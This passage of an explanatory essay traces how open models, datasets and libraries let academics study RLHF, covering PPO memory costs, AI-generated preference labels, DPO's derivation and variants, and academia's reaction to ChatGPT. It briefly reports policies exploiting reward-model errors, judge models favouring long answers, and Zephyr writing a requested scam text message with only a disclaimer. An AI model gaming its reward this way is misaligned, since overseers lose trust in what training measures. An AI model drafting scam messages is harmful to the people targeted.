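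The writer Gwern tried the code that winter and described the attempt in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. Gwern had two consumer GPUs, while OpenAI had used eight data-centre ones, so Gwern had to train on smaller batches. The code also gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place, a rule that made sense only for English prose. Gwern was generating folk tunes in a notation that rarely uses full stops, so nearly every tune got −1 until Gwern found the rule and removed it. After about 7,400 ratings over three months, the trained model's tunes won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the original model's. Gwern suspected the ratings were too few, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some tasks.

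The code also became harder to use over time. When Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the 2019 results, the original program was incompatible with newer GPUs and, at its standard settings, would run only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's text data had also been lost or corrupted. But the code was valuable because it recorded choices that the papers left out or got wrong. For example, the 2020 summarization paper omits a square root from its formula for the reward model's starting weights, so anyone who followed the paper alone would have started with the wrong values.

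Three easier libraries existed by the end of 2022:

- **TRL** dates from March 2020. It trains models from Hugging Face's collection with PPO, under the permissive Apache licence.
- **trlX**, a version of TRL that the open-source group CarperAI expanded for larger models, could handle 33 billion parameters by December 2022.
- **RL4LMs** offered a choice of four reinforcement learning algorithms. Its developers had tested it in about 2,000 experiments.

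### What a PPO run needs

The main technical difficulty was memory. PPO usually keeps four networks loaded at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model (an unchanged copy of the policy, used for the KL penalty) and a value model. The value model predicts a response's final score while the response is still being written. PPO compares this prediction with the actual score to work out which tokens made the response better or worse than expected.

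A parameter usually takes up two bytes. Training needs more, because the standard algorithm for adjusting the parameters, Adam, keeps two running averages for each one, which take another eight bytes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* therefore puts the minimum for training a model with 7 billion parameters at 70 gigabytes. The gradient, which records how each parameter should change, typically adds two bytes per parameter. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the total is:

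| Network | In training? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 12 | 84 GB |
| Value model | Yes | 12 | 84 GB |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 196 GB |

This estimate is low because it leaves out the intermediate results of each calculation. Many programs also keep a more precise copy of the parameters during training, which would add 56 gigabytes. A good consumer GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory, and an A100, the standard data-centre GPU of the time, has 40 or 80. A laboratory with a few desktop machines could not do this, but one with access to an eight-GPU server could.

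By 2023 there were several ways to reduce the memory needed for RLHF. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Adam then needs running averages only for the added parameters, and the frozen model can serve as the reference when they are switched off. Storing the frozen model at one byte per parameter instead of two lets 7 billion parameters fit into 7 gigabytes. In March 2023 Hugging Face published a guide to running RLHF on a 20-billion-parameter model with a single 24-gigabyte consumer GPU.

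*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft software package that ran all three stages of InstructGPT's training with one command. On rented servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, the reinforcement learning stage took 4.1 hours and cost $132 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and took 9 hours and cost $290 for one with 13 billion. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, all three stages took 2.2 hours on a single 48-gigabyte GPU.

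Yao and colleagues ask readers to check the details before comparing these figures with others, because the figures cover one pass through a fixed set of about 132,000 prompts. Their worked examples also use a reward model with only 350 million parameters, which takes less memory and time than InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one. Researchers usually need many runs to find good settings. Even so, a university group could now pay for an experiment out of an ordinary research budget.

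### Models that outsiders could change

Outsiders could download GPT-2 from 2019, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) from 2021 and Meta's OPT models from 2022. These were weaker than the models inside companies, so if RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, it had less to bring out in them.

Meta's LLaMA, released to researchers in February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, was much better for its size. Its licence ruled out commercial use, which mattered little to universities. In March a Stanford group released Alpaca, the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses it had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. This gave other academics a cheap way to do the supervised stage of RLHF. Llama 2 followed in July, with a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meta released the chat models but not the reward models it had used to train them.

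### Comparisons to train on

The five best-known preference datasets came from very different judges:

| Dataset | Released | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | September 2020 | 92,858 | Paid labellers |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set | April 2022 | 161,000 | Crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Early 2023 | 385,563 | Reddit voters |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | April 2023 | 17,966 | Volunteers |
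| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 | GPT-4 |

These sizes depend on what one counts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the size of OpenAI's summary dataset as 193,841, more than twice the number Cui and colleagues give.

OpenAI's summaries were useful mainly for research on summarization. Outsiders later used them to reproduce the 2020 results with open models, and the larger of these beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

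Anthropic's dataset was the first large one to cover general conversation. About 118,000 of its comparisons concern helpfulness and the rest harmlessness. AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue of AI data, lists it as *Anthropic HH-RLHF* under the MIT licence. The dataset became a standard, and four years after its release *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which tests a way of steering models without retraining them, still uses it and calls it one of the most popular datasets for alignment.

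The judgments in Stanford NLP's Stanford Human Preferences dataset (*SHP*) cost nothing to collect because Reddit users had already made them by voting. Each example pairs two comments on the same post, from one of 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so raw scores can mislead. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, the dataset counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later and still scored higher. But votes measure more than helpfulness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompted a language model to guess which comment would get more votes, and the prompt noted that people also upvote entertaining comments. People wrote all the comments, so the dataset contains no examples of the mistakes that language models make.

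OpenAssistant was the most ambitious attempt to replace a company's labelling budget with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's replies. The website awarded points and had leaderboards, including a "Trollboard" for likely troublemakers. The volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings, which were released under a "fully permissive" licence. But a small number of volunteers did a large share of the work, and Cui and colleagues could extract only about 18,000 comparisons from the data, fewer than OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019. Meta collected about 80 times as many comparisons for Llama 2.

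### Labels from stronger models

A cheaper alternative was to have a stronger language model judge which response was better. Anthropic had done this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022), while still using people's judgments for helpfulness. For *AlpacaFarm* (May 2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, paid crowdworkers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while simulated judges built from OpenAI's models cost $6. At those prices, the 50,000 comparisons that Hugging Face considered typical for RLHF would cost $15,000 from people and $300 from models.

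The cheap labels were also fairly accurate. Dubois and colleagues measured how often other judges agreed with the majority vote of three people on each comparison. A fourth person agreed 66% of the time, and a version of the simulated judges that cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons agreed 65% of the time.

But the simulated judges were too consistent. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so a reward model trained on their choices picks up errors, which the policy then exploits. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt as the judge, they saw no over-optimization. A researcher relying on that judge would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it could. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the effect by using 13 different simulated judges and randomly reversing a quarter of the answers.

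These noisy labels were good for comparing methods, but bad for training a model that people would use. Dubois and colleagues started from LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, and then trained it with PPO on labels from different judges. Crowdworkers compared the results with text-davinci-003:

| Source of the labels for PPO | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
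| People | 55% |
| GPT-4, one consistent prompt | 50% |
| Simulated judges with added noise | 43% |
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 44% |

Human labels still gave the best model, but GPT-4's labels gave about half the improvement for a small fraction of the price.

With these cheap labels and open models, academics could investigate the question that had divided Christiano and Habryka. Dubois and colleagues say they were motivated partly by doubts about the value of reinforcement learning. They applied several methods to the same human comparisons. PPO did best, at 55%. Generating 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward reached 51%. Imitating the preferred response in each pair, which is close to how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, reached 38%, worse than no further training. This test was better controlled than any available for OpenAI's own models, but it covered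 only one small model and short exchanges. The raters also liked long answers, and PPO more than doubled the length of the model's answers.

UltraFeedback applied the same idea on a larger scale. For each of 63,967 prompts from public collections, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses make six pairs, so the prompts yielded about 384,000 pairs, or 340,025 without ties. Cui and colleagues say the dataset is at least twice the size of any other of its kind, but their comparison leaves out Stanford Human Preferences, a larger dataset that they used themselves.

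They then trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores alone and tested it on four sets of human judgments. Its choices matched people's preferences 67% of the time on average, and adding human comparisons to its training raised this to 71%. The human data helped most on tests drawn from the same sources as that data. On the one test set that neither version had trained on, the two versions scored 65.1% and 65.2%.

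After this, "human feedback" often meant a model's prediction of what people would say. The field had in a way returned to its practice before 2017, when most researchers used a program as the judge. But GPT-4 could assess almost any text, and its judgements came indirectly from people, because OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. A university model trained on GPT-4's labels learned the preferences of OpenAI's labellers, along with GPT-4's errors. Some researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, while many others kept the old name.

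### Tests that universities could afford

Evaluation, like training, was expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model on 805 instructions. At that rate, a researcher who compared 20 versions of a method before publishing would spend almost $5,000.

AlpacaEval, which grew out of AlpacaFarm in 2023, automated evaluation by having a language model judge how often a system's answers beat text-davinci-003's. It was quick and cheap but favored longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, simulated judges preferred them to text-davinci-003's 61% of the time. ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval, which had no length limit and used slightly different judges.

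Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley helped launch in May 2023, still relied on human judges, whom it attracted by making the test free. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the same kind of formula that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, so its votes are also a source of preference data. RewardBench, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024, tests reward models by checking how often they give the better of two responses a higher score. This let researchers compare reward models without running reinforcement learning.

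### Whether openness came before interest

The timing of the releases fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI released its code and judgments in 2019 and its summary comparisons in 2020. TRL also came out in 2020, and Anthropic released its dataset in April 2022. Yet before 2023, only about one preprint on human feedback appeared each month.

Much of what came later was a response to ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* both mention it in the first sentence of their abstracts. Yao and colleagues write that models like ChatGPT had taken the AI world "by storm", and they named their software after one of them. *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial from January 2023 on redoing OpenAI's summarization work with trlX, begins by saying that ChatGPT's release had made RLHF a hot topic among academics as well as companies.

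The early releases were too incomplete to show that openness made no difference. The data from 2019 and 2020 covered writing style and summaries, and the code suited small models and particular machines. Large-scale data on general conversation arrived only seven months before ChatGPT, which is barely enough time to plan and finish a project. RL4LMs' 2,000 experiments and much of the work on trlX must have begun before ChatGPT came out, so some demand for open tools existed independently of it, although these projects alone can't show how much.

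Download figures from 2022 would help test this view, but the available counts are too recent. Ecosyste.ms recorded 7,698 stars (roughly, bookmarks) for TRL on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2024, and 18,165 in April 2026. A 2026 snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *trl*, shows 2.4 million downloads in a month, many of them probably by automated systems. TRL clearly became popular, but by then it also supported methods other than PPO, including direct preference optimization (DPO).

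### How open inputs shaped the research

The case for openness is stronger as an explanation of who joined and what they worked on. Someone who became curious about RLHF because of ChatGPT in early 2023 could download LLaMA, Anthropic's comparisons and trlX within weeks. Without them, that person could have written about ChatGPT's behaviour but could not have trained anything like it. A curious researcher in 2020 would have been in Gwern's position.

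Researchers also ended up studying what the free data covered. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* tests its method on Reddit threads about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and measures success with a model that Stanford trained on the same kind of votes. This test is convenient and lets others compare their results, but it is very different from the emails, stories and advertisements that OpenAI's customers were asking for in 2021. *WorldPM* (2025) extends the approach to votes from Stack Exchange and Quora as well as Reddit.

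New sets of human data have tended to be smaller and built to answer a particular question. For *SP-Rank* (2026), 1,152 people ranked countries, films or paintings and also predicted how others would rank them. Researchers can use the predictions to study cases where the majority is wrong and a minority knows it. Researchers have also remained interested in games and simulated robots. In *Themis* (2026), Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos offer open software for collecting human judgments in more than 200 simulated environments, and report that an ordinary commercial machine can serve a thousand participants.

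Some groups have released nearly everything needed to repeat their work. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, a set of models with their post-training data, code and instructions. By late 2026 there was enough software to support a separate field, the engineering of reinforcement learning for language models. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) covers this field and cites the RLHF libraries trlX and OpenRLHF, as well as systems for spreading a training run over different kinds of hardware and for providing safe environments where AI agents can practise.

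Practical knowledge has spread more slowly. Nathan Lambert worked at Hugging Face when ChatGPT came out and later wrote a textbook on RLHF, published by Manning. In its preface, he says he is "consistently shocked" by how little information about building such models is public. He found that even basic definitions of common training algorithms were missing.

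## Direct preference optimization: a university method that made the work cheaper

Open data and software let academics repeat what companies had done, but most still followed the procedure OpenAI had designed. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which six researchers at Stanford introduced in May 2023, is the clearest case of academics changing RLHF instead of only using it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model or using reinforcement learning. NeurIPS chose the paper for an oral presentation that year.

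The Stanford team's experiments relied heavily on what others had released: OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons of conversations, the open models GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, and the trlX library.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from what PPO tries to maximize for each prompt x, which is the reward minus the KL penalty:

average over the policy's responses y of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

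Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring responses. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and one scores a point higher than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1.

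The quantity that PPO maximizes equals β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no policy can do better than π*.

Researchers already knew this formula, but it was hard to use because nobody can add up a sum over every possible response. The Stanford team turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

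r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β × log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If y_w is the response that people preferred and y_l is the other one, then:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = sigmoid(β × log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β × log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

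This formula no longer contains a separate reward. It needs only the probabilities that two language models give to two particular responses, which a computer can work out quickly. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and fits it to the comparisons, just as RLHF would fit a reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

Suppose β is 0.1, the paper's default, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the other by 1. The preferred response is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the other is about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The predicted chance that people choose the preferred response is therefore 57%, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training the two models were identical, so the margin was zero, the prediction was 50%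 and the loss was 0.69.

The program corrects the model more when the model's prediction is worse. In this example, the correction is proportional to 43%, the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. At a margin of 3, it would be proportional to about 5%. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weighting, which raised the probability of one response and lowered that of the other. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the model trained this way mostly repeated the word "when".

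The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.55 if the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 1 and that of the other response fell by 4. The lost probability would then have to go to responses that nobody has compared, a problem that critics of DPO later focused on.

DPO is much easier to run than PPO. It needs two networks instead of four, which for a model with 7 billion parameters reduces the memory required from roughly 196 gigabytes to about 98. It also doesn't need new responses from the model during training, which are slow to generate. The loss takes about six lines of code.

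### The Stanford experiments

In the first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews and a program scored the results for positive sentiment, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It even outperformed a version of PPO trained directly on the program's scores.

The second experiment used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

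For the third experiment, the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the ones people had preferred in the dataset, again with GPT-4 as the judge. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

This last experiment had no working version of PPO for comparison. The researchers tried a model that someone else had trained with PPO, from what they call a well-known source, but found no settings at which it beat the original Pythia. Their results therefore show that DPO was better than the PPO available to a good university group in 2023, but companies that had used PPO for years may have had a better version.

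### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Rafailov and colleagues had tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters, and none of their models was a general assistant that people might want to use. Hugging Face built one that October, described in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). The team started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, the dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. They collected no human judgments.

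On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of ten, Zephyr got 7.34 and Meta's Llama 2 chat model, ten times as large, got 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Meta's model won 92.7%. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons to train its model. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and programming. The team had also not tried to make it safe, and when asked to write a scam text message, it wrote one with a disclaimer.

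The team's experiments typically took two to four hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. In 2020, OpenAI needed about 320 GPU-days, or 7,700 GPU-hours, for reinforcement learning on a model of about the same size. Faster GPUs explain part of the difference.

To find out how much DPO contributed, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
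|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then imitation of the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues describe the result in the last row as a large improvement on both tests. On AlpacaEval, however, DPO added only 0.4 points to supervised fine-tuning, well within the margin of error. Learning from the comparisons more clearly outperformed imitating the winning responses. The scores may also overstate Zephyr's quality because GPT-4 both supplied the judgments Zephyr learned from and marked the tests. The team acknowledges that GPT-4 favors models trained on its output.

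A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, showed in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that DPO worked on much larger models. They used Zephyr's DPO settings on their Tülu 2 models, which they had built from Llama 2, and were surprised that the settings worked at every size up to 70 billion parameters. On the largest model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. It made little difference to scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

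DPO also made the largest model's answers 40% longer, and the model's score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the comparisons were mostly in English. Training a model this large still took a lot of computing power, about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, which Google provided through a program for researchers.

### The main variants

Other researchers soon proposed changes to DPO's loss. Three of the best known each address a different fault.

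**IPO** addresses overconfidence. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if the data always favor one response over another, training can push the losing response's probability towards zero, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. Azar and colleagues replaced the loss with a squared distance from a target:

loss = (log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1 / (2β))²

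With β = 0.1, the target is a difference of 5. In the example above the difference is 3, so the loss is 4. A difference of 7 would also give a loss of 4, and training would lower the difference toward 5.

*KTO* (2024) removes the need for pairs by learning from single responses marked good or bad. Chatbot users often give this kind of feedback, but they rarely compare two answers to the same question. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that KTO measures how much more likely a response is than it was under the reference model, and compares that with a baseline. The loss falls when good responses rise above the baseline or bad ones fall below it. Separate weights let a developer treat a bad response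 as more serious than a missed good one.

**SimPO** addresses length and the reference model. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole response, which gives long responses more influence. *SimPO* (2024) divides by the number of tokens and leaves out the reference model:

loss = −log sigmoid((β / length of y_w) × log π(y_w|x) − (β / length of y_l) × log π(y_l|x) − γ)

The number γ is a margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other one. When the researchers removed the division by length, the model tended to give the preferred response the lower score if it was the shorter of the two. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that SimPO's average per token is closer to the measure that matters when a model generates text. Dropping the reference model also saves memory, but only about 14 of DPO's 98 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

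### Where PPO does better

By early 2024, the best results on academic tests often came from DPO, while ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, set out to explain the difference.

They began with an example of what can happen to responses that nobody has compared. It has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible once the second response has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time would minimize it. PPO would never produce that policy, because the KL penalty for using the third response would be infinite.

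The example is a little unfair because real language models give every response some probability, as Rafailov and colleagues assume in their proofs. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a small experiment where the reference model also gave every response some probability. DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23%, though that response was missing from the data.

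They then compared the methods on real tasks. In ordinary conversation, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. On a safety dataset, starting from a model that gave safe answers 42% of the time, PPO reached 99.5% and DPO 55%. DPO reached 72% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, so that its answers looked more like those in the comparisons. Four rounds of generating new responses, labelling them with a reward model and applying DPO raised the figure to 99.9%, but the answers were less helpful than PPO's, and this approach brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

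DPO did worst at programming. On a set of competition problems, supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO solved none. The reward came from running the programs on test cases rather than from human preferences, so the result shows more about learning from correct answers than about learning what people like.

PPO needed careful tuning to achieve this. On introductory problems from another programming test, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes, including much larger batches, raised it to 44.4%. A university group that tried PPO with ordinary settings could easily have concluded that it didn't work, which may be why DPO looked so much better in earlier academic comparisons.

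Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They included many of the people who had applied DPO to Tülu 2, so they had no obvious reason to favor PPO. They trained a Tülu 2 model with 13 billion parameters on five datasets, using the same data for both methods, and gave each model 11 tests:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
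| Programming | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO's lead on safety comes entirely from one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 12 points higher than DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. PPO may have led on reasoning because it made models more likely to work through a problem step by step.

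The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 after training on one set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 after training on UltraFeedback. The model had scored 56.8 before preference training, so some of the data made it worse.

Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best results. Yet the Allen Institute chose DPO for the preference stage of *Tulu 3* (2024), even for the 405-billion-parameter model, presumably because a gain of less than a point wasn't worth the extra cost. It then added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct.

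This combination reflects the usual view that DPO is enough for a developer who has a fixed set of comparisons and wants to improve how a model writes and follows instructions, especially if the model already writes much like the responses in the data. For mathematics and programming, where a program can check new answers, reinforcement learning is usually worth the cost. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as trading robustness for simplicity. It warns that DPO can exploit response length and that mislabelled comparisons can distort what the model learns.

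### Whether the variants were progress

DPO made it easy to write a paper about a new method. A researcher could change one line of the loss, train a model on UltraFeedback in a few hours and have GPT-4 grade the results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists 20 versions of DPO, 19 of them from 2024. Papers on new methods usually reported improvements, but they used different models, data and tests, so readers could not easily tell which changes mattered.

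Li tested all 20 under the same conditions, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. Models trained with the original DPO solved 49.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. Li corrected for the number of comparisons and found no variant significantly better. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li points out that researchers found much the same in 2018 for variants of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images.

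Many variants also combine the same few ideas. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that SimPO leaves out the reference model, as the earlier variant CPO did, and adjusts for length in the same way as ORPO, another earlier variant. SimPO also adds a margin. New variants are still appearing. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) report consistent improvements from keeping the size of DPO's corrections near a target. They are concerned that DPO learns too little once the margin is large, whereas IPO was designed to stop the margin from growing too large.

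Li's test has limits, however. It used school mathematics, which has right answers, but most of these methods were meant to improve open-ended responses. Li also reports a single β of 0.1, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage, since its averages per token are much smaller than the totals that DPO uses. With only five runs per method, the test could miss real improvements, and ORPO's four-point lead over DPO did not pass Li's strict threshold. When Li trained a model with 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, so a researcher who could afford only small models might have rejected the method that worked best on a larger one.

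The variants with the strongest case for being progress changed what data or models a researcher needs. KTO made it possible to train on ratings of single responses, and others have since adapted it to language models that don't write one token after another. SimPO removed the need for a second model. There is much less evidence for variants that only change the loss, and researchers have found larger gains by changing the data. At Princeton, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, kept the original DPO loss but trained only on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts where preferences between responses varied most. Their model did better than one trained on the whole dataset.

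## The view that academics followed the commercial success of chat assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT without a paper, and within a week language researchers were asking each other what was left for them to study. If commercial success drew academics to RLHF, it did so by changing what students, reviewers, employers and funders wanted, before most academics could examine how ChatGPT worked. RLHF was an obvious choice for anyone looking for a new subject, because OpenAI had named it in the launch post.

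### The first weeks

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history in which 19 current and former language researchers describe this period. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, says many of the problems people had been working on "just disappeared" in a day. EMNLP, a leading conference on language research, met a week after ChatGPT's release. Beltagy remembers someone there asking whether it would be the last such conference, and everybody asking what they could still work on. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says a rival's work often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT made entire types of research pointless.

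Students had the most to lose. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says that some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student there, remembers that people who had already started their dissertations had to change their research direction sharply. At the University of Texas, one of Ray Mooney's students considered dropping out because the most important work seemed to be happening in industry.

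Several of the researchers also describe pressure from companies. Jeff Mitchell of the University of Sussex says corporate interests "have changed the way the game is played". Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, says every big corporation is trying to influence what researchers do.

The speakers were recalling events from about two years earlier, and they knew how things had turned out. Quanta also chose the speakers and edited the conversations. The interviews are good evidence of how the period felt and of particular events, such as what people said at EMNLP, but weaker evidence of causes. Someone who changed research topics in 2023 may remember ChatGPT as the reason, even if the InstructGPT paper had interested them for months. The speakers also say very little about RLHF itself.

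### How much of the old research disappeared

The topics that Movva and colleagues found in language-model preprints offer a check on these memories. Several older subjects did lose ground in 2023, but only as a share of a fast-growing total. The monthly figures below are estimates based on their percentages:

| Topic | Share, 2018–2022 | Share, 2023 | Papers a month, 2018–2022 | Papers a month, 2023 |
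|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and embeddings | 7.7% | 2.2% | 14 | 17 |
| Text generation | 3.0% | 1.6% | 5 | 12 |
| Emotion and sentiment | 2.5% | 1.3% | 4 | 10 |
| Summarization and evaluation | 2.0% | 1.4% | 4 | 11 |
| Applications of ChatGPT and similar models | 0.9% | 7.2% | 2 | 56 |

The average for 2018–2022 doesn't show growth within those years, so some of these subjects may have shrunk since 2022. But people were still writing about all of them. "Disappeared" is a better description of how researchers felt about their problems than of what they published. Some of the 2023 papers, though, were probably started before ChatGPT came out.

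Language researchers had had a similar shock before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och, who had recently joined Google. He showed that a translation system kept improving as Google gave it more text, up to more than a trillion words. Professors expected funders to reject their pending grant applications, and doctoral students feared that their dissertations were irrelevant. This account is also from memory, by a co-author who attended the talk. But research on translation continued, and in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won a competition for translating into English.

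Losing a research subject can unsettle researchers without making them leave it, and it doesn't explain why those who leave would choose RLHF. It also can't explain the many newcomers of 2023, who had no language research to lose. Whatever attracted them may have been different from what led established researchers to change direction.

### Jobs

The clearest example of an employer redirecting research comes from a company, Hugging Face. Nazneen Rajani, a researcher there, gave a keynote at EMNLP in December 2022. She told Quanta that a few days later her manager, Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, told her on a call that Hugging Face had fired some of its research team and that the rest would work on either pre-training or post-training. He advised her to choose one if she wanted to stay. Until then, she said, people had mostly done the research they wanted to do.

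Rajani later wrote what she calls "the recipe book" for reproducing ChatGPT in open source. She says this helped her start-up raise a good seed round, the first large investment in a new company.

She was not an academic at the time, but Hugging Face's decision probably affected academics too. The company published its guide to RLHF that month and released Zephyr ten months later. Some of the open work universities relied on therefore came from a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which makes it hard to separate openness from commercial success as explanations.

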